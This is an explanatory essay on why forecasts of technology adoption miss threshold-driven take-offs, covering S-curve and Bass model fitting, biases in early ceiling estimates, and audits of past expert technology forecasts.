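# Why expert forecasts of adoption speed miss threshold-driven diffusion

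## What is threshold-driven diffusion?

Threshold-driven diffusion is the spread of a technology or policy as it becomes cheap enough, reliable enough or common enough for one group of people after another to adopt it. A household willing to pay $100 for a gadget won't buy it at $400 or $200, but will at $99. If many households have similar price limits, sales can stay negligible for years and then reach most of the market within a few more. A forecaster who has seen only the early sales therefore has little evidence for predicting the later rise.

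Adoption often speeds up while the underlying technology improves at a fairly even rate. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) compares the two for 18 products in the United States, from the automobile to the DVD player. The amount of memory that a dollar's worth of magnetic tape could hold grew by about 25% a year between 1952 and 2004. Video recorders, which relied on that tape, went on sale in 1965 and took about 19 years to reach 10% of households, roughly three more to reach 30%, and another two to reach 50%. Mobile phones took 11 years to reach 10%, four more to reach 30%, and another three to reach 50%.

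Adoption of all 18 products grew faster between 10% and 30% than it had before 10%. Not all of them kept accelerating. The dishwasher took about 50 years to reach 10%, ten more to reach 30%, and then another 25 to reach 50%. Every product in the sample eventually passed 50%, so the sample can't show how often a product that starts slowly stays slow.

Products that improved faster were also adopted faster, and the link was stronger early on. In Woo and Magee's simplest regression, the rate of improvement accounted for 45% of the variation between products in the log speed of the first climb to 10% adoption, but only 15% for the climb from 30% to 50%. Improvement matters, but it does not by itself explain why steady progress should produce such uneven adoption.

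### Adoption, diffusion and the S-curve

Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or government to start using a technology or policy. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Some writers define these terms differently. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reserves "diffusion" for the spread of ideas and information about a technology, and "adoption" for people's commitment to using it.

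*Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) points out that the choice at any moment is between adopting a new technology now and putting it off. The benefits arrive over years, but adopters spend much of the money and time for purchase, training and learning at the start, and cannot get it back. When the benefits are uncertain, waiting has a value of its own. A population in which 3% have adopted may therefore contain many people who are waiting rather than refusing.

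The cumulative share of adopters, plotted against time, usually forms an S-curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. The level where it flattens is its ceiling, and the point where its growth starts to slow is its inflection point. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the power used in US manufacturing in 1898, and the share rose until about 1940, when it flattened at around 90%. Hall presumes that other kinds of motor remained better for some specialised uses, which would explain a ceiling below 100%.

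The adoption curve can flatten even while the technology keeps improving. Woo and Magee found no significant difference between early and late rates of improvement during diffusion, and they attribute the slowdown in adoption to saturation, because few potential buyers are left. Their test is weak because the "later" period for each product also includes the earlier period, but saturation alone is enough to flatten the curve.

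Take-off is the first sharp, lasting rise in adoption after a slow start, and it comes well before the inflection point. Its date on the same curve can differ by years depending on how it is defined. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, looked for the first year in which a product's sales growth was unusually large for its existing level of sales. For 16 categories of household durables introduced after the Second World War, that year came on average six years after launch, at a market penetration of 1.7%. Hall suggests that one might instead use the point where the curve bends upward most sharply, which falls at 15% to 20% adoption for the usual mathematical forms.

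### Cost, reliability and use by others

An adoption threshold is the level of price, reliability or use by others at which a given adopter switches. The most familiar threshold is cost, as with light bulbs made from light-emitting diodes (LEDs). *Light-emitting diode lighting products* (Gerke, 2020) reports that the price of LEDs per unit of light fell about tenfold every decade from the 1960s onward. Yet LEDs made up 0.8% of installed lights in the United States in 2010 and 8% in 2015. The share of U.S. homes using LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting then rose from 4% in 2015 to 47% in 2020, according to *Nearly half of U.S. households use LED bulbs for all or most* (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2022).

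Gerke considers price the most important driver of LED adoption, but US efficiency standards also effectively phased out traditional incandescent bulbs from 2012, and many electricity companies subsidised the replacements. LEDs are a real example of a price falling within what people were willing to pay, but the effect of price is hard to separate from the effects of the standards and subsidies.

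Poor reliability can hold a product back at any price. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, the idea of the light bulb was about 60 years old when Thomas Edison set his staff to work on one in 1878, but existing bulbs burnt out within a few minutes. A household might tolerate a bulb that lasts some weeks, but it has no use for one that lasts minutes, and halving the price would hardly change that. Early LED bulbs also had quality problems, and the US Department of Energy judged most of the LED replacement bulbs on sale in 2008 to be poor. By 2015, after their cost had fallen 94% in seven years, LEDs were still only 6% of installed bulbs of the standard household shape.

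Use by others matters most for things like messaging services. Someone whose friends all use a different service gains little by joining, however cheap and dependable it is. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. One person joins when a single friend has, another when half the group has, and a third only when staying out becomes a nuisance. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) describes how adoption spreads from a few people with a threshold of zero to those with slightly higher thresholds, and continues until there are too few users to meet anyone else's threshold.

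Often a technology lacks a complement, something else it needs to be useful. Electric cars need charging stations, and Edison's bulbs needed a supply of electricity. The lack of a complement can delay adoption even after the product's own price and quality are acceptable.

### A falling price, worked through

A small calculation shows how steady change produces a sudden rise. Suppose each potential buyer of a product has a maximum price. The median maximum is $100, and the maximums follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithm of price) with a log standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two thirds of buyers between $61 and $165. The product goes on sale at $400, and its price falls 20% a year. Each person buys as soon as the price drops below their maximum.

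| Year | Price | Share who have adopted | Gain on previous year (points) | Straight line through years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 1 | $320 | 1.0% | 0.7 | – |
| 2 | $256 | 3.0% | 2.0 | 3.0% |
| 3 | $205 | 7.6% | 4.6 | 7.6% |
| 4 | $164 | 16.2% | 8.6 | 12.2% |
| 5 | $131 | 29.4% | 13.2 | 16.7% |
| 6 | $105 | 46.2% | 16.8 | 21.3% |
| 7 | $84 | 63.7% | 17.5 | 25.9% |
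| 8 | $67 | 78.7% | 15.0 | 30.5% |

The price falls by the same percentage every year, but the number of buyers with limits near the current price changes. Hardly any buyers have limits near $300, so a 20% cut from there brings in almost nobody. The same cut brings in a sixth of the population at around $100, because many buyers have limits close to that price. The inflection point comes shortly after year 6, when the price passes the median limit.

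A forecaster at year 3 who draws a straight line through the last two observations expects 26% adoption by year 7, but the actual figure is 64%. The managers Golder and Tellis spoke with also tended to forecast linear sales growth, and many did not know that successful durables usually had a distinct take-off. Assuming constant percentage growth instead overestimates adoption. Adoption multiplied by about 2.5 between years 2 and 3, and a forecaster who extended that rate would expect the whole population to adopt before year 6.

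In this example, no buyer copies another, hears about the product from another or benefits from another's purchase. A sudden rise in adoption therefore does not prove imitation, although people often read it that way. In 1961, the economist Edwin Mansfield justified the logistic curve, a common formula for the S-curve, by assuming that news of an innovation spreads by word of mouth. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, derives the same curve with every potential adopter fully informed from the start. The curve appears if the break-even point for adoption falls at a constant percentage rate through a population with a suitable spread of circumstances.

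David had come to this view through the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn harvesting machine that spread in the American Midwest before the Civil War. The reaper saved labour but cost a fixed sum, so it paid only on farms above a certain acreage. Before smaller farms would adopt it, that acreage had to fall and the machine had to improve; hearing about it was not enough. In marketing research, where the assumption of contagion between buyers has been strongest, van den Bulte and Stremersch's *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* likewise notes growing scepticism about the importance of contagion.

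The two mechanisms produce different patterns in adoption data, but perhaps not early enough to help a forecaster. One test uses the rate at which the remaining non-adopters adopt, divided by the share who have already adopted. Young proves that under word of mouth this ratio must fall throughout. In the falling-price example it also falls until the inflection point and then begins to rise, so this test could not distinguish the two mechanisms from the first six years of data.

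One can describe any rising curve as a falling price passing through a set of thresholds if one can choose the thresholds afterwards. Young therefore says that a model of this type has no predictive power without more knowledge of both the thresholds and the path of the price. The example works because it stipulates both, but a forecaster has to find out what they are.

### What a forecast can get wrong

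A full forecast of adoption includes four separate predictions, each of which can be wrong while the others are right: when adoption takes off, how fast it then climbs, where it levels off, and which product wins.

The date of adoption depends heavily on people's price limits. If the median buyer in the example would pay $50 instead of $100, the curve would keep its shape but shift about three years later, the time the price takes to halve. A forecaster who fully understood the mechanism could still be wrong by three years if they misjudged what people would pay.

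The speed of adoption depends on how widely the limits are spread, as well as on how fast the price falls. If the log standard deviation of the limits is 1 instead of 0.5, the inflection point doesn't move, but adoption takes about nine years instead of four and a half to climb from 16% to 84%. Adoption speeds differ by this much or more in practice. According to Hall, the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of US households to three quarters, while the video cassette recorder took less than ten.

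The ceiling is 100% in the example only because the price never stops falling. If the price stopped falling at $80, adoption would stop at 67%, and forecasters could not predict this from the first seven years of data.

Predicting whether and when people will adopt a technology is different from predicting which product will win. Video recorders are the standard example, since their total sales may have been much easier to predict than which format would win. Someone who foresaw that households would buy recorders, and when, could still have backed Betamax against VHS and lost. Hall notes that VHS had an early advantage in recording length, and that most observers attribute its victory to buyers' desire for a large range of pre-recorded tapes. Where network effects are strong, small early events can decide which product wins, sometimes in favour of the inferior design.

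Separating these errors helps when judging old forecasts, because a prediction for a single year combines the first three. A forecast of 30 per cent adoption by year 5 can be correct by luck if adoption takes off later than the forecaster expected but then climbs more steeply.

### What counts as adoption

The measured rate of adoption also depends on what is counted. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026) gives three figures from the same survey of American homes in 2024: 90% used LED bulbs, 63% used them for most or all of their indoor lighting, and 37% used only LEDs indoors. A forecast of 90% adoption would be correct by the first measure but far too high by the third.

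Measuring adoption by sales gives yet another result. By late 2017, LEDs made up more than half of US sales of standard household bulbs, according to Gerke, only two years after they made up 8% of all installed lights. Their share of sales can be much higher than their share of installed lights because many people replace a bulb only when the old one fails.

For technologies that people use rather than install, it is important to distinguish between having ever used something, using it regularly, and intensity of use, meaning how much adopters use it. In a fixed population, the share who have ever used something cannot fall, even if regular use collapses. Hall gives the hula hoop as an example of something that spread rapidly and then disappeared. In a survey that asked people whether they had ever tried one, the share answering yes would have stayed near its peak long after most had stopped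 using it. Hall suspects that such reversals are more common for practices, such as diets or management methods, than for physical products, possibly because people are more reluctant to give up something they spent money on than something they spent time and effort on.

Intensity can also keep rising after the number of regular users has levelled off. Two people who use a navigation app every week count equally as regular users, even if one looks up a single address and the other follows its directions all day. The earlier electric motor curve is closer to a measure of intensity because it counts horsepower, not factories. A factory that ran one electric motor alongside its steam engine would count as an adopter but add very little to that curve. A power company planning its generating capacity needed the horsepower figure, while a motor salesman looking for new customers would have wanted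 the number of factories.

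## Why do curves fitted to early adoption data mislead?

A forecaster can fit an S-curve to a few years of adoption figures and extend it to predict later adoption. The curve often matches past data closely, but its predictions are much less reliable when most of the adoption is still to come, because early figures reveal a lot about how fast adoption is growing but very little about the level at which it will stop.

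### The logistic and Bass equations

The most common S-curve is the logistic. If Y is the number of adopters, it grows at the rate

dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/L)

where k is the growth rate at the very start and L is the ceiling. The bracket acts as a brake. It is close to 1 while few people have adopted, so early growth is almost exponential, and it shrinks to zero as Y approaches L. Solving the equation gives

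Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. On a logistic curve this always comes at half the ceiling.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting:

dY/dt = (p + qY/m)(m − Y)

Here m is the size of the market, so m − Y is the number of people who have yet to adopt. In each period, a fraction p of them adopt because of outside influence, such as advertising. A further fraction, qY/m, adopt by imitation, and this fraction grows with the number of adopters. The model becomes the logistic when p is zero, and sales are highest on the first day when q is zero.

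Sales in the Bass model peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. If q is 0.4, the peak comes after nine years when p is 0.01 and after 15 years when p is 0.001. A forecaster who misjudges the initial trickle of buyers can therefore misdate the peak by several years.

According to *The Bass Model*, a technical note on marketing, firms that have observed sales for a few periods can use them to estimate the model's parameters p, q and m. But according to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, stable estimates require data that include both the take-off and the slowdown, which are the two events a forecaster most wants to predict.

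### Fast growth towards an unknown ceiling

Suppose two products have each reached 1% of households, and both follow logistic curves with a growth constant k of 0.3 a year. The first will level off at 20% of households and the second at 80%. The first is now growing at 28.5% a year and the second at 29.6%. Ordinary errors in sales figures would hide this difference of about one percentage point, which is the only sign that the second market will end up four times as large as the first.

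Perfect data would solve this problem only if adoption followed a logistic curve. In a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls linearly as adoption rises, but real markets need not behave that way. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct a family of S-curves on which growth stays exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. The curves are identical below half the lowest ceiling, so no amount of error-free data from that range can distinguish them. Someone who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get a definite ceiling, but the number comes from the assumption about how growth slows.

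The falling-price example in the previous section shows the effect. It has no measurement error, and everyone eventually buys, so the true ceiling is 100%. Its curve is slightly different from a logistic, however. Each year, a forecaster could draw the one logistic curve that passes exactly through the latest three observations:

| Year of forecast | Adoption so far | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
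|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6% | 22% |
| 4 | 16.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 29.4% | 64% |
| 6 | 46.2% | 85% |
| 7 | 63.7% | 98% |

In year 3, the forecaster would have estimated a ceiling that adoption passes in year 5. The estimate is nearly right by year 7, when adoption has already passed the inflection point.

Sandberg and colleagues note that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards about twice the current level. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows unusually early. Early estimates of the inflection point have a similar problem. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated disease outbreak, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one occurred.

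Early adopters may also differ from later ones. If enthusiasts buy for reasons that the majority don't share, forecasters can't tell from their purchases when the majority will buy or how many of them will. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two simulations, yet the case curves are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply, so any forecast based on the first 18 days would be the same for both.

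Real epidemics have produced similar failures. In April 2020 a data scientist fitted an S-curve to COVID-19 cases in the United States, and it matched the data closely until new cases departed from it. A peer-reviewed paper published that July predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues, who collected these cases, partly blame government failures and second and third waves, which a single S-curve cannot represent. They did not survey COVID-19 forecasts systematically, so the examples can't show how often such fits failed. S-curves did fit the early Chinese outbreaks well, but researchers fitted them after the outbreaks had ended.

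### How far out are the estimates?

Measuring the error requires curves whose true ceilings are known. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) generated logistic curves with a known ceiling and moderate random noise, cut them off at various points, and fitted a curve to the 50 annual observations before each cut. Wagenvoort ran 10,000 simulations for each cut-off point.

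When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 of the true value, even though the fitting method assumed the right curve and the right kind of noise. The median estimate of the inflection point was seven years ahead instead of ten. Forecasts stayed close to the true curve until about 20% of the ceiling and then fell below it. Wagenvoort connects this pattern with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate technologies in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The estimated growth rate was almost exactly right throughout.

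Most software fits curves by ordinary non-linear least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the raw adoption figures. On the same simulated data, this method's median estimate was closer to the true ceiling, at 0.7 times its value, but the estimates varied far more. A quarter were below 0.2 times the true ceiling, and another quarter were above 20 times. A forecaster who uses the method once therefore has a fair chance of greatly overestimating the ceiling, even though the median estimate is too low.

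The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the climb to the ceiling. Doubling the number of observations before the 5% mark reduces the scatter, but the extra years come from the flat beginning of the curve, which contains almost no information about how the curve ends. When Wagenvoort used the Gompertz curve, an S-curve with an earlier inflection point, the bias disappeared once the data covered about 20% of the climb. With a low level of one type of noise and a suitable fitting method, there was hardly any bias.

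Early fits can also greatly overestimate growth. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) fitted S-curves to monthly counts of papers in 148 research fields, using either the first third or the first two thirds of each series to forecast three years ahead. They compared the results with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from recent values without assuming an S-curve. The median errors were similar, at 36% for the S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean error was 985% for the S-curves and 50% for ARIMA. In a few fields that had hardly grown, the fitting procedure placed a steep take-off just after the last observation, where there were no data to rule it out. Publication counts are not adoption figures, but fitting an S-curve to a product with flat sales carries the same risk.

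Wagenvoort also devised a correction for the low ceiling estimates. Early data give good estimates of the growth rate and the amount of noise, so the forecaster uses these to simulate many curves with a known ceiling, cuts them off at different stages, and fits each one. The fits show how far the estimated ceiling falls short at each stage. The forecaster then finds the stage at which the simulated fits put the inflection point as far ahead as the real fit does, and divides the real estimate by the fraction of the true ceiling that those simulated fits typically return. If that fraction is 0.4, an estimate of 20% becomes 50%.

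In simulations cut off at 5%, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 times the true ceiling to about 1, with half of the estimates between 0.6 and 1.25. It works less well when the noise is greater. With twice as much noise and data ending between 1% and 5%, the median corrected estimate was only 0.3 to 0.8 times the true ceiling. The method also requires the forecaster to know what kind of noise the data contain, and it fails for noise of a fixed absolute size, because simulating such noise correctly requires knowing the ceiling in advance.

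Wagenvoort applied the correction to electric cars and projected that their share of new car sales would rise from about 20% in 2024 to about 70% in 2030. But the projection is based on 15 annual observations that are roughly four times as noisy as the simulated data on which the method did well. Wagenvoort presents it as a demonstration of the method, not a firm forecast.

### Bias in the Bass model

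Marketing researchers had found similar problems in the Bass model long before. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined three regularities in published estimates. The estimated market size was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation. The estimated strength of imitation tended to fall both as researchers added later data and as the estimated market size rose.

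Because of the first regularity, a fitted Bass curve often implies that the market is nearly full, no matter when the data end. The others bear on the dispute over whether buyers influence each other. If q shrinks as the record gets longer, a high q from a short record is weak evidence that buyers were copying one another.

Later work showed that the estimates can drift in either direction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002) used simulations and 12 real adoption series in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*. When the adoption curve had a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows, adding data lowered the estimated market size and raised the estimated strength of imitation, the opposite of the usual pattern. A forecaster therefore can't correct every Bass estimate by scaling it up, because the right direction depends on the shape of the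 part of the curve not yet observed.

### Borrowing from completed curves

A forecaster who has only the beginning of one technology's curve can still use the completed curves of others. Wagenvoort and three colleagues collected 1,362 historical series and reduced them to 120 distinct, mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. After adjusting for each technology's speed, timing and ceiling, they found that the 120 curves had much the same shape, between the logistic and the Gompertz, with the inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling.

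They then forecast each series from a point partway through its history. They start with a range of plausible ceilings and narrow it as the data allow. Before the fit, the most likely ceiling is 36 times current adoption. This starting assumption, which they checked against the historical series, supplies some of the information that an early series lacks.

The table shows the typical forecast error, averaged over all later stages of adoption. An error factor of 2 means the forecast was either double or half the actual figure.

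| Adoption at time of forecast, as share of ceiling | Intermediate curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Wagenvoort describes forecasts from the 5% mark as typically "within a factor of two", but the errors in the detailed results correspond to a factor of about 2.5. That is still useful for a forecast that may look decades ahead. The bias had also largely gone, as the median forecast from the 5% mark was about 7% too low. At the 50% mark it was about 35% too high. The Gompertz curve had smaller errors from 10% onwards, but its forecasts from the 5% mark were typically about half the actual figure.

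Each forecast also came with a range of probabilities. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, 90% fall below the 90th, and so on. The original forecasts from the 5% mark missed this standard by up to 30 percentage points, mainly because too many technologies ended up in the top part of their range. Wagenvoort and colleagues stretched the ranges, mostly upwards, which cut the largest gap to 14 points. They got almost the same result when they calculated how much to stretch each technology's range using only the other technologies. However, good calibration can require very wide ranges. The thesis's 90% range for the world's solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year.

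In another test, the researchers supplied each technology's final ceiling and predicted when adoption would reach half of it. Using data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, the median prediction was 7.9 years too late. Using data up to 10%, it was 1.6 years too late. So even a forecaster who knew the ceiling in advance would have predicted the halfway point too late for most of these technologies.

The collection includes only technologies that reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings, so the error factors measure how well the method forecasts technologies that succeed. A forecaster can't tell whether a product with a few early buyers will be one of them. The forecaster also can't know that adoption is at 5% of its ceiling, because the ceiling is what they are trying to estimate. Wagenvoort and colleagues also used all 120 full histories to choose the common shape of the curve, although they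 think this improved the results only slightly.

### A forecast made before launch

One of the Bass model's best-known successful forecasts used no sales data. In 1992, Bass and colleagues forecast five years of subscriptions to a planned satellite television service, as they report in *DIRECTV* (2001). They based the model's parameters partly on a survey of potential customers' stated intentions and partly on what they call "guessing by analogy" with earlier products. They judged the forecast "quite good" compared with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

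The forecast avoided the main weakness of early curve fits because its market size did not come from the first few points on a curve. People who have not yet bought a product can give some idea of whether they would, and the history of an earlier product includes both its take-off and its slowdown. A small simulation by Sandberg and colleagues also suggests that outside knowledge helps. In each of 500 runs, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy observations before the inflection point. The estimates averaged 0.88 of the true ceiling when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it.

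DIRECTV is a single case, and the people who reported the forecast's success had made the forecast. Firms have less reason to publish pre-launch forecasts that failed. Analogy also depends on choosing the right earlier product. The video recorder and the clothes washer were both durable goods that most American households eventually bought, but a forecaster in the 1990s who compared satellite television with the video recorder would have expected much faster adoption than one who compared it with the clothes washer. Forecasters must also choose an equation. Gentry (2003), in *Forecasting Consumer Adoption of Technological Innovation*, tested several pre-launch models on eight consumer electronics products, including satellite receivers, and began from a consensus among researchers that no single model is best for every situation.

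### Thresholds that leave no trace

A fitted curve reflects outside events only after they have changed the adoption figures. Nuclear power grew rapidly in the 1970s, until a series of major accidents and the resulting regulations abruptly slowed it. Wagenvoort uses it as a deliberately hard test because its later growth differed sharply from anything the early data suggested. Adoption can also speed up abruptly when a product becomes cheap or reliable enough for a large group of people who previously had no use for it.

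Suppose the price in the earlier example again starts at $400 and falls 20% a year, but the population now consists of two groups. The median price limit is $100 in the first group, which has 20% of the people, and $10 in the second, which has the other 80%. The limits within each group are spread as widely as before. By year 9 the price is $54, and 17.9% of the population have adopted. Sales have been slowing for several years. A logistic curve through the last three observations has a ceiling of about 21%, and the forecaster has good reason to trust it because the data run well past an inflection point.

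The price then keeps falling at the same rate. Adoption is still only 22% in year 12, but it reaches 40% in year 15 and 67% in year 17. In year 9 the second group accounted for only about 0.03 percentage points of adoption, so the sales figures up to that point would have looked the same if its members would not buy the product at any price. To tell the two cases apart, the forecaster would have needed to find out how much non-buyers were willing to pay.

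## Do experts expect adoption too late or too early?

Curves fitted to early data tend to come out too low, and many people believe experts' forecasts do too. *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks?*, published by strategy+business, argues that experts "massively underestimate" the growth of new technologies, with examples including the iPhone, Amazon Prime, the mass-market car and solar power. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* starts from the opposite impression, that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, and treats computers and wireless telephony as exceptions.

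Individual examples can support either view, but several researchers have taken whole collections of old forecasts and checked as many as they could. Where they could measure timing, they found that the predicted dates were too late about as often as too early. However, their methods leave out some of the most important errors.

### What the audits found

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports eight experts' judgments of how many had arrived. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares about 300 predictions with when the events actually happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applies the same method to 16 documents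 from 1964 to 2000, using only forecasts at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses what five publications from 1991 to 2000, one of them a novel, predicted about ground warfare in 2020.

| Audit | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Judges' average rating was at least "a good prediction" that had come true | About 45% correct | Could only detect forecasts that were too early |
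| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Even |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | Same rule, or within the predicted range of dates | 37% for technology | Even |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | System exists by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 out of 1 | Could only detect forecasts that were too early |

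Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a ten-year forecast as correct only if it was at most three years out. Kott and Perconti required only that someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or begun using it experimentally. They deliberately didn't measure adoption, because armies often wait for a war before putting a new weapon into service. Their result suggests that experts can foresee which systems will exist, but it reveals little about how fast those systems will spread.

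Kott and Perconti also describe TechCast, a project that forecast adoption directly by naming the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. The project reported average errors of +3/−1 years at a ten-year horizon. It apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether technologies had reached 30%, which makes these small errors less impressive.

The hit rates in the table are hard to judge. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds that baseline unconvincing. Muehlhauser had commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would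 be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

### Errors that the audits miss

Mullins could calculate timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, because events that have not happened have no dates. Excluding these forecasts can hide optimism. For example, suppose experts expected ten technologies to arrive in 2000, but three arrived in 1990, three arrived in 2010 and four never arrived. The average error for the six that arrived would be zero, even though seven of the ten forecasts were too optimistic.

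The pattern was similar in a 1964 survey by RAND, an American research organisation, which supplied nearly all the expert-opinion forecasts in Mullins's sample. In 19 of about 60 forecasts, the predicted events came on average six years earlier than the experts had expected, but most of the other events had still not happened when Mullins checked. The same group of experts therefore expected many events too late and many others too early. The six-year figure is also uncertain because some forecasts were vaguely worded. For example, the survey predicted lightweight rocket weapons for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942.

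The audits also leave out technologies that spread without anyone predicting them, because the researchers started from published predictions. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. The omission makes experts as a group look more optimistic than they were, because the audits don't count a survey's failure to mention an important technology as an error.

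### Solar power and human hibernation

Solar power is the best-documented case of repeated underestimates. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, but capacity passed that level in early 2015. It was about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, so the projection implied growth of about 11% a year, while actual growth was about 45%. According to strategy+business, the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the agency's solar forecasts and found that they had lagged behind actual growth for 15 years in a row.

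The IEA presents its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, so part of the error came from policies that later became more generous. Cheaper panels, new kinds of finance and government support also reinforced one another as the industry grew, and a projection that treats them separately would miss that effect. Even so, 15 years of errors in the same direction are strong evidence that something was wrong with the agency's method, though much weaker evidence about experts in general, because they come from one organisation forecasting one technology.

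Kahn and Wiener's list includes many innovations that they expected too early, such as human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and undersea colonies. Some failed because nobody could make them work. Others, such as automated grocery and department stores, were feasible, but shoppers did not want them. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

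People remember forecasts that were too low better than forecasts that were too high. They still quote the doubts about computers of Ken Olsen, a leading figure in the development of minicomputers, because computers are now everywhere. Nothing in daily life reminds them that futurists once expected people to hibernate. Most famous misses are therefore forecasts about technologies that succeeded, and such forecasts will look too low on average even if the forecasters had no bias. Muehlhauser found the same problem in debates about long-range forecasting, where each side usually lists a few old forecasts that support its view.

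### Why experts might lean one way

Most people are bad at extending exponential growth in their heads. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rapidly growing series and asked them to predict later values. In some tasks, two thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast similarly found in 2020 that Americans perceived the early growth of coronavirus cases as roughly linear.

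Professional forecasters, however, can calculate exponential growth with a spreadsheet, and adoption is close to exponential only at the start. A roughly linear forecast can work well on other parts of the curve. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) asked 250 British managers with forecasting experience to predict how older technologies would lose ground to newer ones. Their forecasts tended to be linear, but when pooled they were about as accurate as the best diffusion models in the study. The managers who saw the data in tables instead of graphs were more accurate than all the models. Sales cannot fall below zero, which makes decline easier to forecast in one respect, so the result may not apply to a technology that is just taking off.

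The IEA's solar projections looked like steady lines, so a habit of extending recent trends would explain them more directly. But extending trends has one of the best records of any forecasting method. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the success in computers and communications to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967.

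A forecast's accuracy depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. In the earlier falling-price example, a forecaster could have extended the price trend accurately but not the adoption trend. To forecast adoption from price, though, the forecaster would still need to estimate what buyers will pay.

Commercial incentives could push forecasts either way. A company selling a new product gains from predictions of fast growth, but strategy+business suggests that forecasters often suffer more for being too optimistic than for being too cautious. The evidence is better in transport, where a high demand forecast can help a project win approval. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the information behind decisions to invest in new transport projects is usually highly inaccurate and biased. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether poor data, psychology or political and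 economic pressure best explained the errors.

There is less evidence about technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents succeeded about as often as those from other sources, which is slight evidence against commercial motives having a large effect. But they did not compare forecasters by how much they stood to gain. Many forecasters may simply have had little reason to be accurate, since Muehlhauser found that the people who made or funded even the most prominent long-range studies seem never to have checked the forecasts.

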